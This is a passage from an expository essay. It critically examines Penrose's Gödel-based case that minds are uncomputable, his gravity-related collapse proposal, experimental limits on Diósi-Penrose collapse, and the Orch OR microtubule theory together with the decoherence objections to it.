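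Penrose answers that self-trust is harmless if it covers only a certain kind of sentence. He imagines a believer that pronounces only on P-sentences and accepts exactly the true ones. It can reflect privately that all its pronouncements are true. The troublesome sentence G is not a P-sentence for this believer, so it never has to pronounce on G. *Shadows of the Mind* limits the robots' official assertions in the same way.

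This answers the charge that trusting oneself is always contradictory, but Penrose's believer avoids contradiction only because it is uncomputable. If it were a program, "I never accept G" would be a P-sentence, and the contradiction would return. We can avoid the contradiction either by denying that we are programs, as Penrose does, or by denying that we are certain of our own soundness, as Chalmers does. Gödel's second theorem already implies that a consistent program cannot prove its own consistency, so the argument depends on showing that humans have a certainty that programs lack. Penrose argues that the purpose of a proof is to produce belief, so anyone who uses a method of proof must believe it is sound. Mathematicians do trust their methods, but Frege also trusted his, which turned out to be inconsistent, so this kind of trust is not certainty.

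Limiting the robots' assertions also leaves the reasoning behind them unrestricted. "I am F" is a statement about all of one's methods of proof, including those used to reason about that statement. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument*, found that the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, and that its premises are then inconsistent. Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, proved that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Stern also constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a peculiarity of that theory that makes the argument implausible.

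Koellner (2018) shows in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, a system whose notions of truth and provability can apply to sentences that contain them. DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same is true of the claim that some problems are absolutely unsolvable. These results hold even under stronger assumptions about what the mind can prove. The argument might still work in a different theory, but that theory would need its own justification, so the argument would no longer follow from Gödel's theorem alone.

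### Ideal mathematicians and real ones

Penrose argues that no sound machine could produce exactly the P-sentences that humans could establish in principle, given unlimited time and the correction of all errors. It is a further, empirical claim that real mathematicians do something that programs cannot. Conclusions about the brain depend on this second claim, because it concerns real mathematicians rather than ideal ones. Penrose accepts that the whole mathematical community might conceivably be computational even if the ideal it strives for is not. He rejects this possibility because he thinks it would leave the striving unexplained, but the program that corrects its own answers about P-sentences provides one explanation.

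The philosopher Tim Maudlin went further, arguing that a mathematician's behaviour could never show that the mathematician is uncomputable, because any person's lifetime output is finite and some program could reproduce it. Penrose replied that, by this reasoning, no finite set of observations could ever support a theory in physics, and that storing all the answers in advance is hopeless. A table for every conversation of 100 yes-or-no questions would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰ cases, about 10³⁰, and whoever wrote it would already need to understand the subject. Both replies are fair, and they imply that to support the empirical claim, someone would have to find a task at which mathematicians reliably succeed and programs of reasonable size do not, and explain why an uncomputable process is the best explanation. In 1990 Penrose guessed that no ordinary computer would properly pass Turing's test of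 conversation in the foreseeable future, and in 1996 he expected sensitive enough questioning to expose a computer's lack of understanding in most cases.

By 2026, AI systems had settled problems that mathematicians had left open, and some of the results had been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These systems run on ordinary computers, so finding such proofs does not require uncomputable physics. This makes it much harder to defend the empirical claim by pointing to original mathematics as something only brains can do. These proofs do not affect the ideal claim. Lean checks proofs by fixed rules, so a program that listed all valid proofs would eventually reach every theorem provable in it. If those rules are consistent, no proof in Lean can establish their own Gödel sentence, and Penrose claims that ideal mathematicians could go on recognising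 such sentences without limit.

### What would follow if the argument were sound

Suppose the argument succeeded and real mathematicians came close enough to the ideal for it to apply to them. If their thought depends on their brains, then no Turing machine, with or without coin tosses, could simulate everything their brains do. Some physical process in the brain would be uncomputable, and the bold physical Church-Turing thesis would be false. Gödel would have concluded instead that the mind is not reducible to the brain, which he regarded as, to all appearances, a finite machine. Penrose holds that minds depend on the same laws as everything else, so he attributes the uncomputability to those laws.

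If the argument is right, the missing law would also have to be very powerful. For P-sentences alone, an oracle for the halting problem would be enough, since it could supply all the true ones. But Penrose notes that the same reasoning applies to more complex sentences, such as statements about which machines with a halting oracle ever stop. A brain with a halting oracle could not settle all of these, so the law would have to provide something stronger. The reasoning then repeats for each stronger oracle, in a sequence that Penrose sees no clear way to end. This is hard to reconcile with the hope for an exact mathematical law of collapse, because if physicists wrote one down, mathematicians could apply Gödel's method to whatever a brain governed by it could prove, just as Lucas did with machines.

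## A collapse rule that is neither random nor computable

Penrose concluded by elimination that the missing uncomputable law must be a law of collapse. Classical physics and the Schrödinger equation are deterministic, and a program can simulate them to any accuracy, at least from ordinary starting conditions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an exception, in which the ordinary wave equation turns a computable starting wave into an uncomputable one. In the foreword to *A Computable Universe*, Penrose grants that such cases may matter but sets them aside. Collapse is the main process for which physicists have no agreed law. In the standard theory its outcomes are random, and random bits with computable probabilities do not let a machine decide any new questions. Penrose therefore supposes that in certain brain structures a "subtle non-computational decision" replaces the random choice.

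Penrose has a separate reason for thinking that collapse is a physical event. A system that jumps from a superposition to a single outcome is not obeying the Schrödinger equation, so the two halves of quantum theory contradict each other. Many-worlds theories avoid the contradiction by leaving out the jump, but Penrose finds them inadequate because they do not describe the single world we observe. This argument supports a new theory of collapse, but collapse in that theory could be just as random as in the old one. The claim that the new theory is uncomputable rests mainly on the argument from Gödel's theorem, and so has the same difficulties.

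### How long a superposition lasts

Penrose's name for a physical collapse is objective reduction, or OR. In general relativity mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places brings with it a superposition of two differently curved space-times. Penrose argues that this superposition is unstable and lasts for a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same estimate independently.

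To calculate E_G, we subtract one mass density from the other. The result, δρ(r), is positive where only the first arrangement has mass and negative where only the second does. In the convention of Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, the self-energy is

E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For a uniform ball of mass m and radius R in two places far apart, this comes to about 1.2Gm²/R. A water droplet with a radius of one micrometre has a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so its superposition would last roughly 0.08 seconds. The lifetime falls with the fifth power of the radius. A droplet a tenth as wide would stay in superposition for about two hours, and one ten times as wide for less than a millionth of a second. These figures are rough, because they treat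 the water as perfectly smooth and because physicists use different numerical factors in the formula.

The formula gives a typical time for the collapse, which Penrose compares to the lifetime of an unstable nucleus, but not its outcome. The amplitudes do not appear in the formula, so a droplet's superposition with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 typically lasts as long as one with equal amplitudes, and the Born rule must be assumed or derived separately. When Maudlin took Penrose to be placing the uncomputability in the timing, Penrose replied in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that it was "not so much a question of when, but of which".

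### What might make the choice uncomputable

Penrose has no formula for which outcome a collapse produces, but he gives examples of uncomputable laws and suggests where a real one might come from.

Penrose's examples are toy universes. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, the state of one such universe is a pair of numbers, and the next pair depends on whether a universal Turing machine halts when given one of those numbers. In *Shadows of the Mind*, the next state depends on whether a given set of tiles can cover an infinite plane, a problem Robert Berger proved undecidable in the 1960s. Each state determines the next, but a program simulating either universe could run forever on a single step. These examples show that a law can be both deterministic and uncomputable. They aren't evidence that our universe has such a law, because Penrose built an undecidable problem into each one.

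In 1958 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov proved that no program can decide, for every pair of four-dimensional spaces made of finitely many blocks, whether the two are the same space cut up differently. A search will find a match if there is one, but otherwise it may never end. Space-time has four dimensions, and OR selects one of several possible shapes for it, so a full theory of collapse might involve problems of this kind. Penrose called his reasons for expecting an uncomputable theory "admittedly far from conclusive".

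The suggestion is weak even as a hint. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, Markov's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all cases. The two space-times of a displaced droplet differ only by a slight change in curvature, so they are plainly the same topologically, and the droplet's collapse to one place or the other does not depend on an undecidable question.

### Collapse laws that a program can simulate

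The Ghirardi-Rimini-Weber theory covers both the time of a collapse and its outcome. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers et al., 2025) gives the theory's two constants as a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ collapses per particle per second and a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres for the region to which each collapse confines the particle. Collapses follow a Poisson process (*An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, 2026), so a collapse is equally likely in every second, whatever has happened before.

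A program with a supply of random bits can simulate N particles under this law:

1. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1. The next collapse comes after −ln(u)/(10⁻¹⁶N) seconds.
2. Solve the Schrödinger equation up to that moment.
3. Pick one of the particles at random, and pick a centre for the collapse with the probabilities that the theory assigns to each place, which depend on the wave function.
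4. Multiply the wave function by a narrow bell-shaped curve around that centre, rescale it so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to step 1.

A speck of matter with 10²⁰ protons and neutrons, about a sixth of a milligram, undergoes a collapse every ten-thousandth of a second on average. Each step is computable apart from the random numbers, so the branch simulation applies, and a brain governed by this law could decide only what a Turing machine can.

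Penrose finds the theory interesting but ad hoc, because its constants have no connection with the rest of physics. Diósi proposed a similar model in 1989 in which gravity supplies the constants. Ghirardi, Grassi and Rimini found problems with it and fixed them by adding a new constant. Penrose regards the revised model as extremely close to OR. Its outcomes are entirely random, but he sees no essential incompatibility between the model and an uncomputable choice of outcome. Uncomputability is therefore an optional addition to gravity-related collapse, since the same collapses could happen at the same times with an ordinary random choice among the outcomes.

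A collapse law can also be both nonrandom and computable. In *Pilot-waves and copilot-particles* (van de Walle, 2025), the wave function guides a particle, as in Bohm's theory, and also gradually shrinks towards the particle's position. The particle's starting point determines the outcome, and van de Walle derives the Born rule instead of assuming it. Anything uncomputable in the outcomes would come from the starting point.

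Penrose has speculated that the apparent randomness of collapse might come from chaotic behaviour in a non-linear version of quantum mechanics, where the parts of a superposition affect each other's evolution. *The inconsistency of linear dynamics and Born's rule* (2021) supports part of this by proving that linear evolution cannot produce collapse with the Born probabilities. It also describes a non-linear law that produces such collapse for two states, but leaves the general case open. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, say that it would be surprising if the Born rule emerged from non-linear gravitational dynamics, and that the burden of proof lies with those who claim it does.

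Non-linear gravity might let computers solve some problems faster, but this would not be hypercomputation. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (Mygdalas, 2026) shows that if gravity is classical and responds to the average position of a particle in superposition, a device could quickly solve NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Fedida and Kent answer that the actual speedup is unknown, because it depends on how precisely anyone could measure such weak gravitational fields.

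### The Born-rule dilemma

An uncomputable choice has to be useful to a brain and consistent with the evidence for the Born rule, and these requirements are hard to satisfy together. If the outcomes are independent and follow the Born rule with computable probabilities, the theorem of De Leeuw and colleagues implies that they are useless for hypercomputation.

Now suppose that the outcomes answer a question somebody has chosen. An experimenter prepares a system that encodes program 7, with equal amplitudes for "halts" and "never halts", and lets it collapse. If the outcome is always the right answer, repeating this twenty times would give twenty identical results. Under the Born rule the chance of that is 1 in 524,288, so the results would visibly violate the rule.

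A collapse rule that only slightly favours the right answer still violates the Born rule. If the right answer comes up 51 per cent of the time instead of the expected 50, a user needs about 62,500 runs for the bias to stand out by five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. A physicist would then have equally strong evidence against the Born rule from the same runs, because the user's only information comes from the departure from the expected frequencies.

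Penrose could reply that experiments have not tested the relevant collapses. In his view, the surroundings trigger almost all ordinary collapses, and their random influences swamp the effects of the new theory. An uncomputable choice would appear only where a large superposition survives long enough to collapse by itself. No experiment has yet measured the frequencies of outcomes in such a collapse, so this reply is consistent with the evidence. But it requires the Born rule to fail in those cases, and the time formula gives no reason to expect that.

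### Answers hidden in apparent noise

The dilemma has a gap because it assumes that the user consults a new collapse each time the question comes up. Suppose a series of collapses with equal amplitudes yields the digits of Chaitin's Ω in order. Ω is Martin-Löf random, so no computer analysis of the record would show a departure from the Born rule, yet a machine that stored the digits could solve the halting problem. If asked the same question twice, it would consult its memory rather than a second collapse. The Kučera-Gács theorem implies that there are many other sequences of this kind.

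A collapse law that produced a noncomputable sequence of digits would also have to determine which devices receive which digits. If every device received the digits from the beginning, any two devices would produce identical records, and anyone who compared their first 100 outcomes would see a match that would have a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ if the outcomes were random. If all the collapses in the universe drew on a single list, each brain would receive scattered digits and would need to know their positions in the list to use them.

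Even every second digit of Ω would not be enough to solve the halting problem. In the 1980s the Dutch logician Michiel van Lambalgen proved that if alternating the bits of two records gives a Martin-Löf random sequence, then each record is random even for tests that can consult the other. Suppose one of the records could be used to solve the halting problem. The other would then be random relative to the halting problem, and no such sequence can help to solve it. So at most one of the two records can be used this way, and in the case of Ω, neither the odd-numbered digits nor the even-numbered digits can.

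This is awkward for Penrose, who needs a community of mathematicians with the same ability. If two of them could each solve the halting problem from the outcomes of their own collapses, the combined record of those outcomes would fail some computable test. One mathematician with this ability could tell the others the answers, but Penrose does not describe mathematical understanding that way.

However, a computable test may be impossible to find in practice. Suppose the outcome for program n is the right answer, but reversed whenever the next bit of a good pseudo-random generator is 1. Each consultation uses a fresh bit, so repeating a question gives what look like fair coin tosses. Someone who knows the generator can undo the reversals and read the answer, but someone who doesn't might search for it for longer than the age of the universe. The dilemma therefore does not strictly prove that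 useful collapses would be noticed. But the brain would also have to undo the reversals to use the answers, so natural selection would have had to find a generator that physicists cannot.

All these schemes also need a law of nature that contains unlimited information about the halting problem, which Levin's Independence Postulate rules out. Penrose's argument requires more than a halting oracle. The foreword to *A Computable Universe* describes a "cautious oracle", which, given a mathematical sentence, correctly reports whether it is true, reports that it cannot decide, or never answers. Penrose concludes that Gödel's reasoning goes beyond even this device, and concedes that it is hard to imagine how a physical theory could include such an ability.

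### Entangled pairs

Because of entanglement, a deterministic collapse rule also has to be uncomputable. Otherwise, Bob could learn the rule and receive messages from Alice faster than light. Bendersky and colleagues remark that this signalling would be trivial if Alice and Bob already knew how to compute the rule.

Suppose a brain gets uncomputable answers from collapse, these answers amount to a halting oracle, and a program with a halting oracle can calculate the collapse rule. If Bob has such a brain, he can find a round and a setting for which his result depends on Alice's setting, and use that result to read a message from her. To prevent such signalling, the rule must remain uncomputable even for someone who has every answer that collapses supply. This requirement fits Penrose's view that no fixed oracle captures human understanding, but it also means that people whose insight depends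 on the rule could never use it to predict a particular outcome.

*Bell's Theorem, Non-Computability and Conformal Cyclic Cosmology* (2021) uses uncomputability to challenge an assumption of Bell's theorem, that the hidden state of the particles is statistically independent of the settings the experimenters choose. The paper proposes that some combinations of states and settings are inconsistent with the laws of physics, and that no program can determine which. If so, the assumption fails, and the particles need no hidden influence on each other. This is closer to Penrose's hopes for physics than to his claims about minds, since it provides no way to get answers from the uncomputable law.

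A collapse rule could also give random outcomes at each site and carry the answer only in the correlation between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a box the number of the same program, and each box returns a fair coin toss, but the two bits agree if the program halts and differ if it does not. Each box gives 0 and 1 equally often, neither person can use the boxes to send a message, and repeating a question gives fresh bits. Yet Alice and Bob can solve a case of the halting problem by comparing their bits. *Computability limits non-local correlations* (Islam and Wehner, 2012) concludes that if some functions are uncomputable, nature must limit such correlations more strictly than the ban on signalling does.

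Quantum mechanics gives a probability for two bits agreeing as well as for each bit. A rule that made them always agree or never agree, depending on whether a program halts, would therefore break the Born rule, and comparing the records would reveal this. The same problem would arise under Penrose's proposal, which might seem to suit such a rule because he expects a single choice to affect thousands of neurons at once.

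### Unpredictability without probabilities

Aaronson has proposed a form of unpredictability that follows neither a fixed rule nor a set of odds. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, and it applies to events that, unlike the roll of a die, have no known odds. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that the universe may contain "freebits", quantum states to which physics assigns no probabilities. A candidate is a photon of the cosmic background radiation that has travelled undisturbed since the early universe. If such a photon reached a brain and the brain amplified its effects, nobody could have predicted the resulting decision, even statistically.

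The uncertainty is about the state before the measurement. Once the state is given, the outcomes follow the Born rule, so Aaronson is not proposing a new selection rule. He thinks collapse theories spoil the clean rules of quantum mechanics, and notes that the known ones slightly violate the conservation of energy. Freebits are meant to leave room for free choice. Aaronson takes up the philosopher Carl Hoefer's idea that we may regard a person's decision as explaining the earlier state of the photon, rather than the reverse. He allows this only for states that nobody could have recorded without disturbing them, which keeps these backward explanations from forming a loop.

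Freebits do not let a machine reliably compute more than a Turing machine can. The theorem on random bits does not cover them, since the branch simulation needs a probability for each branch and freebits have none. Without probabilities, a machine counts as reliable only if it gives the right answer whatever state its freebits are in. A Turing machine can therefore get the right answer by simulating the machine with every freebit set to 0 and following the branches of any later measurements. A particular series of freebits might contain the answers to the halting problem, but only by luck, as with coin tosses.

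### Quantum gravity as a source of uncomputable truths

Some physicists argue that collapse is non-algorithmic because of limits on what a formal physical theory can prove. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) treat quantum gravity as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms from which algorithms derive every prediction, including space-time itself. By Gödel's theorem, if this system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove some true sentence. Faizal and colleagues conclude that a complete theory needs an extra, non-algorithmic layer, a "truth predicate" that certifies truths no program can list. They place gravity-related collapse in this layer because, they argue, quantum logic is undecidable and so a proper collapse mechanism must lie beyond algorithms. In a companion essay, *Quantum gravity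 cannot be both consistent and complete* (2025), they call such collapse "neither random nor algorithmic nor computational". They also conclude that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

Evan Redden's comment on the argument, *Provability vs. Execution*, responds with the example of John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule. A program can compute the next step from any pattern, but no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. This undecidability limits what anyone can prove about the grid's whole future, but it does not stop the grid from running. Likewise, a universe could be computable from one moment to the next and still raise undecidable questions.

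Redden's objection seems right. To show that collapse is uncomputable, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that a physical process settles an undecidable question in a finite time. Their examples do not do this. One is whether a material has a gap between its two lowest energies. This question is undecidable for idealised materials of unlimited size, but for any finite piece, a program can calculate the energies as accurately as we like.

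The argument also misstates Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits proofs that a particular string is complex. According to Faizal and colleagues, the theorem makes every sufficiently complex sentence undecidable. But if s is a string of a million coin tosses, the sentence "s = s" is almost certainly as complex as s, and it can be proved in one line.

Even a correct version would not specify how collapse selects an outcome. A truth predicate sorts sentences into true and false, but Faizal and colleagues do not say which sentence determines whether a droplet ends up on the left or the right, or why the results should have the Born frequencies. In a later letter replying to a different discussion of their work, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) took no position on whether human insight depends on quantum processes in the brain, and said that they did not rely on any particular interpretation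 of quantum measurement. The second point makes the claim about collapse harder to sustain, since in some interpretations no collapse occurs.

### Experiments on gravity-related collapse

Experiments have so far tested gravity-related collapse only indirectly. If a proton were a mathematical point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so a theory has to spread each particle's mass over some width R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse. Physicists can treat R₀ as an unknown constant or, following Penrose, set it to the distance over which an atomic nucleus in the material spreads, which leaves no adjustable parameter.

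In Diósi's random dynamics, the noise that causes collapse also jostles every particle, and charged particles emit radiation when they accelerate. The predicted amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for it deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported the result in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021). According to Curceanu and colleagues, a germanium detector inside copper and lead shielding collected data for about 62 days. It recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, where known sources of background should have produced 506. The excess was too small to count as a signal, so R₀ had to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. If R₀ were equal to the spread of a nucleus in the cold germanium crystal, which is about a tenth of that length, the detector should have recorded roughly 140,000 extra events.

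Two larger searches have since raised the limit. These are the figures in Diósi's convention, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Experiment | Material | Exposure | Photon energies (keV) | R₀ is at least (10⁻¹⁰ m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | germanium | about 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 0.54 |
| Majorana, 2022, later corrected | enriched germanium | 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 0.87 |
| XENONnT | liquid xenon | 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 |

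XENONnT is a dark-matter detector in the same Italian laboratory. At the low energies it measures, radiation from an atom's electrons partly cancels radiation from its protons. Aprile and colleagues were the first to account for this in a search, and the first to exclude some of the originally proposed values for the continuous version of the Ghirardi-Rimini-Weber theory.

The experiments rule out Diósi's dynamics combined with Penrose's choice of R₀, but they allow larger values. R₀ can be up to roughly 10⁻⁷ metres, more than 200 times the XENONnT limit, and collapse would still remove superpositions of objects about ten micrometres across before a human eye could notice them. Theories with a different kind of noise might also be consistent with the experiments, since noise without high frequencies would produce less high-energy radiation. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local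 gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes a collapse mechanism that has no universal noise and predicts no such radiation.

None of the searches tested Penrose's formula for the lifetime of a superposition. He has not specified the dynamics of collapse, so his proposal makes no prediction about radiation, and the failure of a random dynamics is not evidence against an uncomputable one. A direct test would put a small object, such as a tiny mirror, into a superposition of two places and check whether it collapsed in the time the formula predicts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed such an experiment in 2003, and in 2012 he hoped for results within several years. As of October 2026, according to Curceanu and colleagues, the test still required better laboratory techniques, mainly because heat and other disturbances from the surroundings destroy the superposition first.

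## Whether neurons could supply or use such a process

Suppose collapse does follow an uncomputable law of the kind Penrose proposes. A brain could compute with it only if its neurons met four conditions:

1. Some quantum event in a neuron has an outcome that the Schrödinger equation leaves open.
2. The neuron amplifies that outcome until it affects a spike, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal to each other.
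3. Random disturbances from surrounding molecules do not settle the outcome first.
4. The brain can put a particular question to the event and read the outcome as the answer.

Nerve cells can easily meet the conditions on outcomes and amplification. A rod cell in the retina responds to a single photon. One light-sensitive molecule absorbs the photon and starts a chain of reactions that changes the current through the cell's membrane. If a patch of retina absorbs one photon on average from a dim flash, the chance that it absorbs none is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Whether a person sees a very faint flash can therefore depend on quantum events. But these probabilities are computable, and absorbing the photon doesn't give the person the answer to any problem they might want to solve.

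### Noise in ordinary neurons

Neurons also generate their own noise. Their ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that let charged atoms through, open and close at irregular times because molecules jostle them. The fluctuations of thousands of channels mostly average out, but in rats' smell-receptor cells the opening of a single channel can trigger a spike.

Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are noisier. A spike arriving at a synapse may release packets of a chemical transmitter, each containing thousands of molecules. In 1956 Ian Boyd and Robert Martin stimulated the nerve to a cat's muscle 198 times under conditions that suppressed most of the release, and the average response was 2.33 packets. If packets are released independently at random, about 19 of the trials should produce none, and they counted 18 such trials. Many synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important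 for memory, release transmitter in response to fewer than a third of spikes.

This noise may well be quantum in origin. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimates that a water molecule at body temperature has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, a tenth of the molecule's width. An uncertainty of that size in a molecule's position makes its direction after a collision uncertain by several degrees, and later collisions increase the uncertainty.

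The origin of the noise makes no difference to computing power. A program can calculate a synapse's release probability from its recent history and then toss coins to decide whether it releases a packet. The errors in these probabilities add up over time, but the program can keep the total as small as we like. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, put the brain's activity at about 10¹⁶ synaptic transmissions per second, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ in eighty years. If the program calculates each probability to within 4 × 10⁻²⁹, which takes about 95 binary digits, the chance of any pattern of releases over the whole lifetime will be right to within one in a thousand. Even if the true probabilities were uncomputable numbers, their later digits would have almost no effect within a lifetime.

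A Turing machine could run this simulation, provided nothing else in the brain is uncomputable, though no real computer could. The brain can direct a signal to the noise in the sense that it can influence a synapse's release probability. But once that probability is fixed, whether the packet appears is random.

### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed Orch OR in the 1990s to explain how a brain could use something other than randomness. They proposed that the quantum events occur in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that stiffen cells and act as tracks for transporting material. The microtubule walls are made of the protein tubulin, usually arranged in 13 columns. A neuron contains about 10⁹ tubulins.

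In early versions of the theory, each tubulin switched between two shapes. Moving so many heavy atomic nuclei takes energy and generates heat, and the 2014 version relies only on the direction of each tubulin's electric or magnetic dipole. The proposed cycle runs as follows:

1. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set the states of tubulins in its cell body and dendrites, the branches that receive signals.
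2. Many tubulins enter superpositions of two dipole states. They become entangled along the microtubules, and with tubulins in neighbouring neurons through pores called gap junctions.
3. The joint state evolves by the Schrödinger equation, as in a quantum computer, while more tubulins join it.
4. When the superposition has lasted for about the time that Penrose's formula allows, the whole state collapses at once. Hameroff and Penrose identify this with a moment of consciousness.
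5. The collapse leaves every tubulin in a definite state. These states influence whether the neuron fires and where it sends material for strengthening synapses.

The uncomputable law would act in the collapse, by selecting which tubulin states result.

The formula determines how many tubulins must take part. Shifting an electron by a nanometre moves a nearby carbon nucleus by about its own width, a few millionths of a nanometre. Each displaced nucleus adds about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules to the gravitational self-energy. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves of 40 cycles per second, needs about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, which would take 4 × 10¹⁴ displaced carbon nuclei. One tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon atoms, so roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins must take part. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰, close enough for such a rough calculation. If 0.1 per cent of the tubulins in each neuron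 took part, the state would extend over 20,000 neurons. A collapse after half a second would need only about 10⁹ tubulins.

Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a warm, wet object to stay in superposition, so the 2014 paper offers an alternative in which collapses come after about 10⁻⁸ seconds. In this version, microtubule vibrations at slightly different frequencies, such as 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, would produce a beat of 40 cycles per second, which would set the rhythm of conscious moments.

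Faster collapse requires more mass. By the same formula, a lifetime of 10⁻⁸ seconds needs 2.5 million times as many tubulins, about 5 × 10¹⁶. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that this would involve 10⁹ neurons, one per cent of the brain's neurons, which requires about 5 per cent of the tubulins in each neuron to take part. With the earlier figure of 0.1 per cent, the state would extend over half the neurons in the brain. Collapse in this version also sets the phase of an oscillation, whereas in the older version it chose between two states. It is unclear how a phase could carry the answer to a mathematical question.

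The proposed effect on firing has little support. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from cortical neurons in which the voltage that triggers a spike varies more than the standard model of the neuron predicts, and suggest that microtubules cause the variation. In a 2007 response to the recordings, David McCormick and colleagues argued that the trigger voltage only appears to vary so much because the electrode is in the cell body, while spikes begin in the axon, the neuron's output fibre.

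Hameroff and Penrose say least about how a brain would encode a question in the state that collapses. Synapses may set the tubulin states, but a pattern of dipoles stands for "does program 7 halt?" only under some code that the brain uses. Another brain could use the same pattern for a different question. Gravity depends on how mass and energy are arranged, so a gravitational law would have to treat the same pattern in the same way, whatever it stood for. Natural selection could in principle have fitted the code to the law. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules first evolved to do useful quantum computing without any special collapse, and became better isolated later. This is a reasonable account of how quantum computing in cells might have started, but it does not explain how the brain came to use a code in which the outcomes are correct answers.

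### How long a microtubule could stay in superposition

Hameroff and Penrose agree with their critics that the tubulins must stay isolated, because a collapse triggered by the surroundings would have an effectively random outcome.

Noise after the collapse is a much smaller problem. Suppose a collapse always gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but noisy synapses reversed it 40 per cent of the time. The brain could ask the question about 130 times and take the majority answer, which would be right 99 per cent of the time. At 40 collapses per second this would take just over three seconds. (Reliable answers from repeated collapses would still conflict with the Born rule, as explained above.)

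Tegmark calculated how quickly the surroundings would destroy superpositions in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a superposition of firing and not firing puts a million ions on both sides at once. One collision with a water molecule would reveal which side an ion is on. A single ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a million ions would lose theirs in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a pulse of electric polarisation in two places along the tube at once. The pulse carries a charge of about a thousand electrons, and the nearest ion outside the tube would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second.

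In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted that neurons cannot be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but objected that Orch OR does not involve travelling pulses. They made three changes to Tegmark's microtubule calculation:

- The two parts of the superposition are as far apart as the width of an atomic nucleus, where Tegmark had assumed at least the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres.
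- Tubulin acts on its surroundings through its dipole, which has a weaker effect at a distance than a net charge.
- The surrounding medium weakens electric forces by a factor of about ten.

These changes raise the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. Hagan and colleagues then suggest that a gel of the protein actin forms around the microtubules and arranges the nearby water into ordered layers. This would raise the time to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, which is long enough for the original theory. The gel would liquefy after each collapse to let signals in and out. At 40 collapses per second, it would have to set and liquefy every 25 milliseconds.

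The first correction is fair, because Tegmark did calculate the lifetime of a different superposition. But Hagan and colleagues put the dipole of one tubulin into their formula, and Orch OR needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a single entangled state. If a separate ion disturbs each tubulin and the disturbances don't cancel, the formula implies that N tubulins lose coherence √N times as fast as one, or about 140,000 times as fast for Orch OR. The estimate of 10⁻⁴ seconds then falls to less than a nanosecond, and even the estimate of a tenth of a second in the gel falls to less than a microsecond.

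Hagan and colleagues also point out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, contrary to experience. They acknowledge that their corrected version has the same defect. This defect is a reason to distrust their longer times as well as Tegmark's short one.

Some supporters of quantum theories of mind accept much of the criticism. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, the physicist Henry Stapp's reply to Tegmark, concedes that contact with the surroundings destroys the effects that quantum computers use, but defends a different theory that does not need them. Rosa and Faber's *Quantum Models of Mind* concludes that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark has not ruled out every quantum account of the brain.

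Hameroff and his colleagues also hope that a constant supply of energy protects superpositions in microtubules, as it does in a laser. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed in the 1960s that vibrating molecules supplied with enough energy could gather into a single shared vibration, called a Fröhlich condensate. *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009) reports calculations by Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues that distinguish weak, strong and coherent condensates. Mechanical energy might produce a strong condensate, but no amount of it produces the coherent kind that the theory would need. Terahertz radiation or a microwave reactor might produce a coherent condensate.

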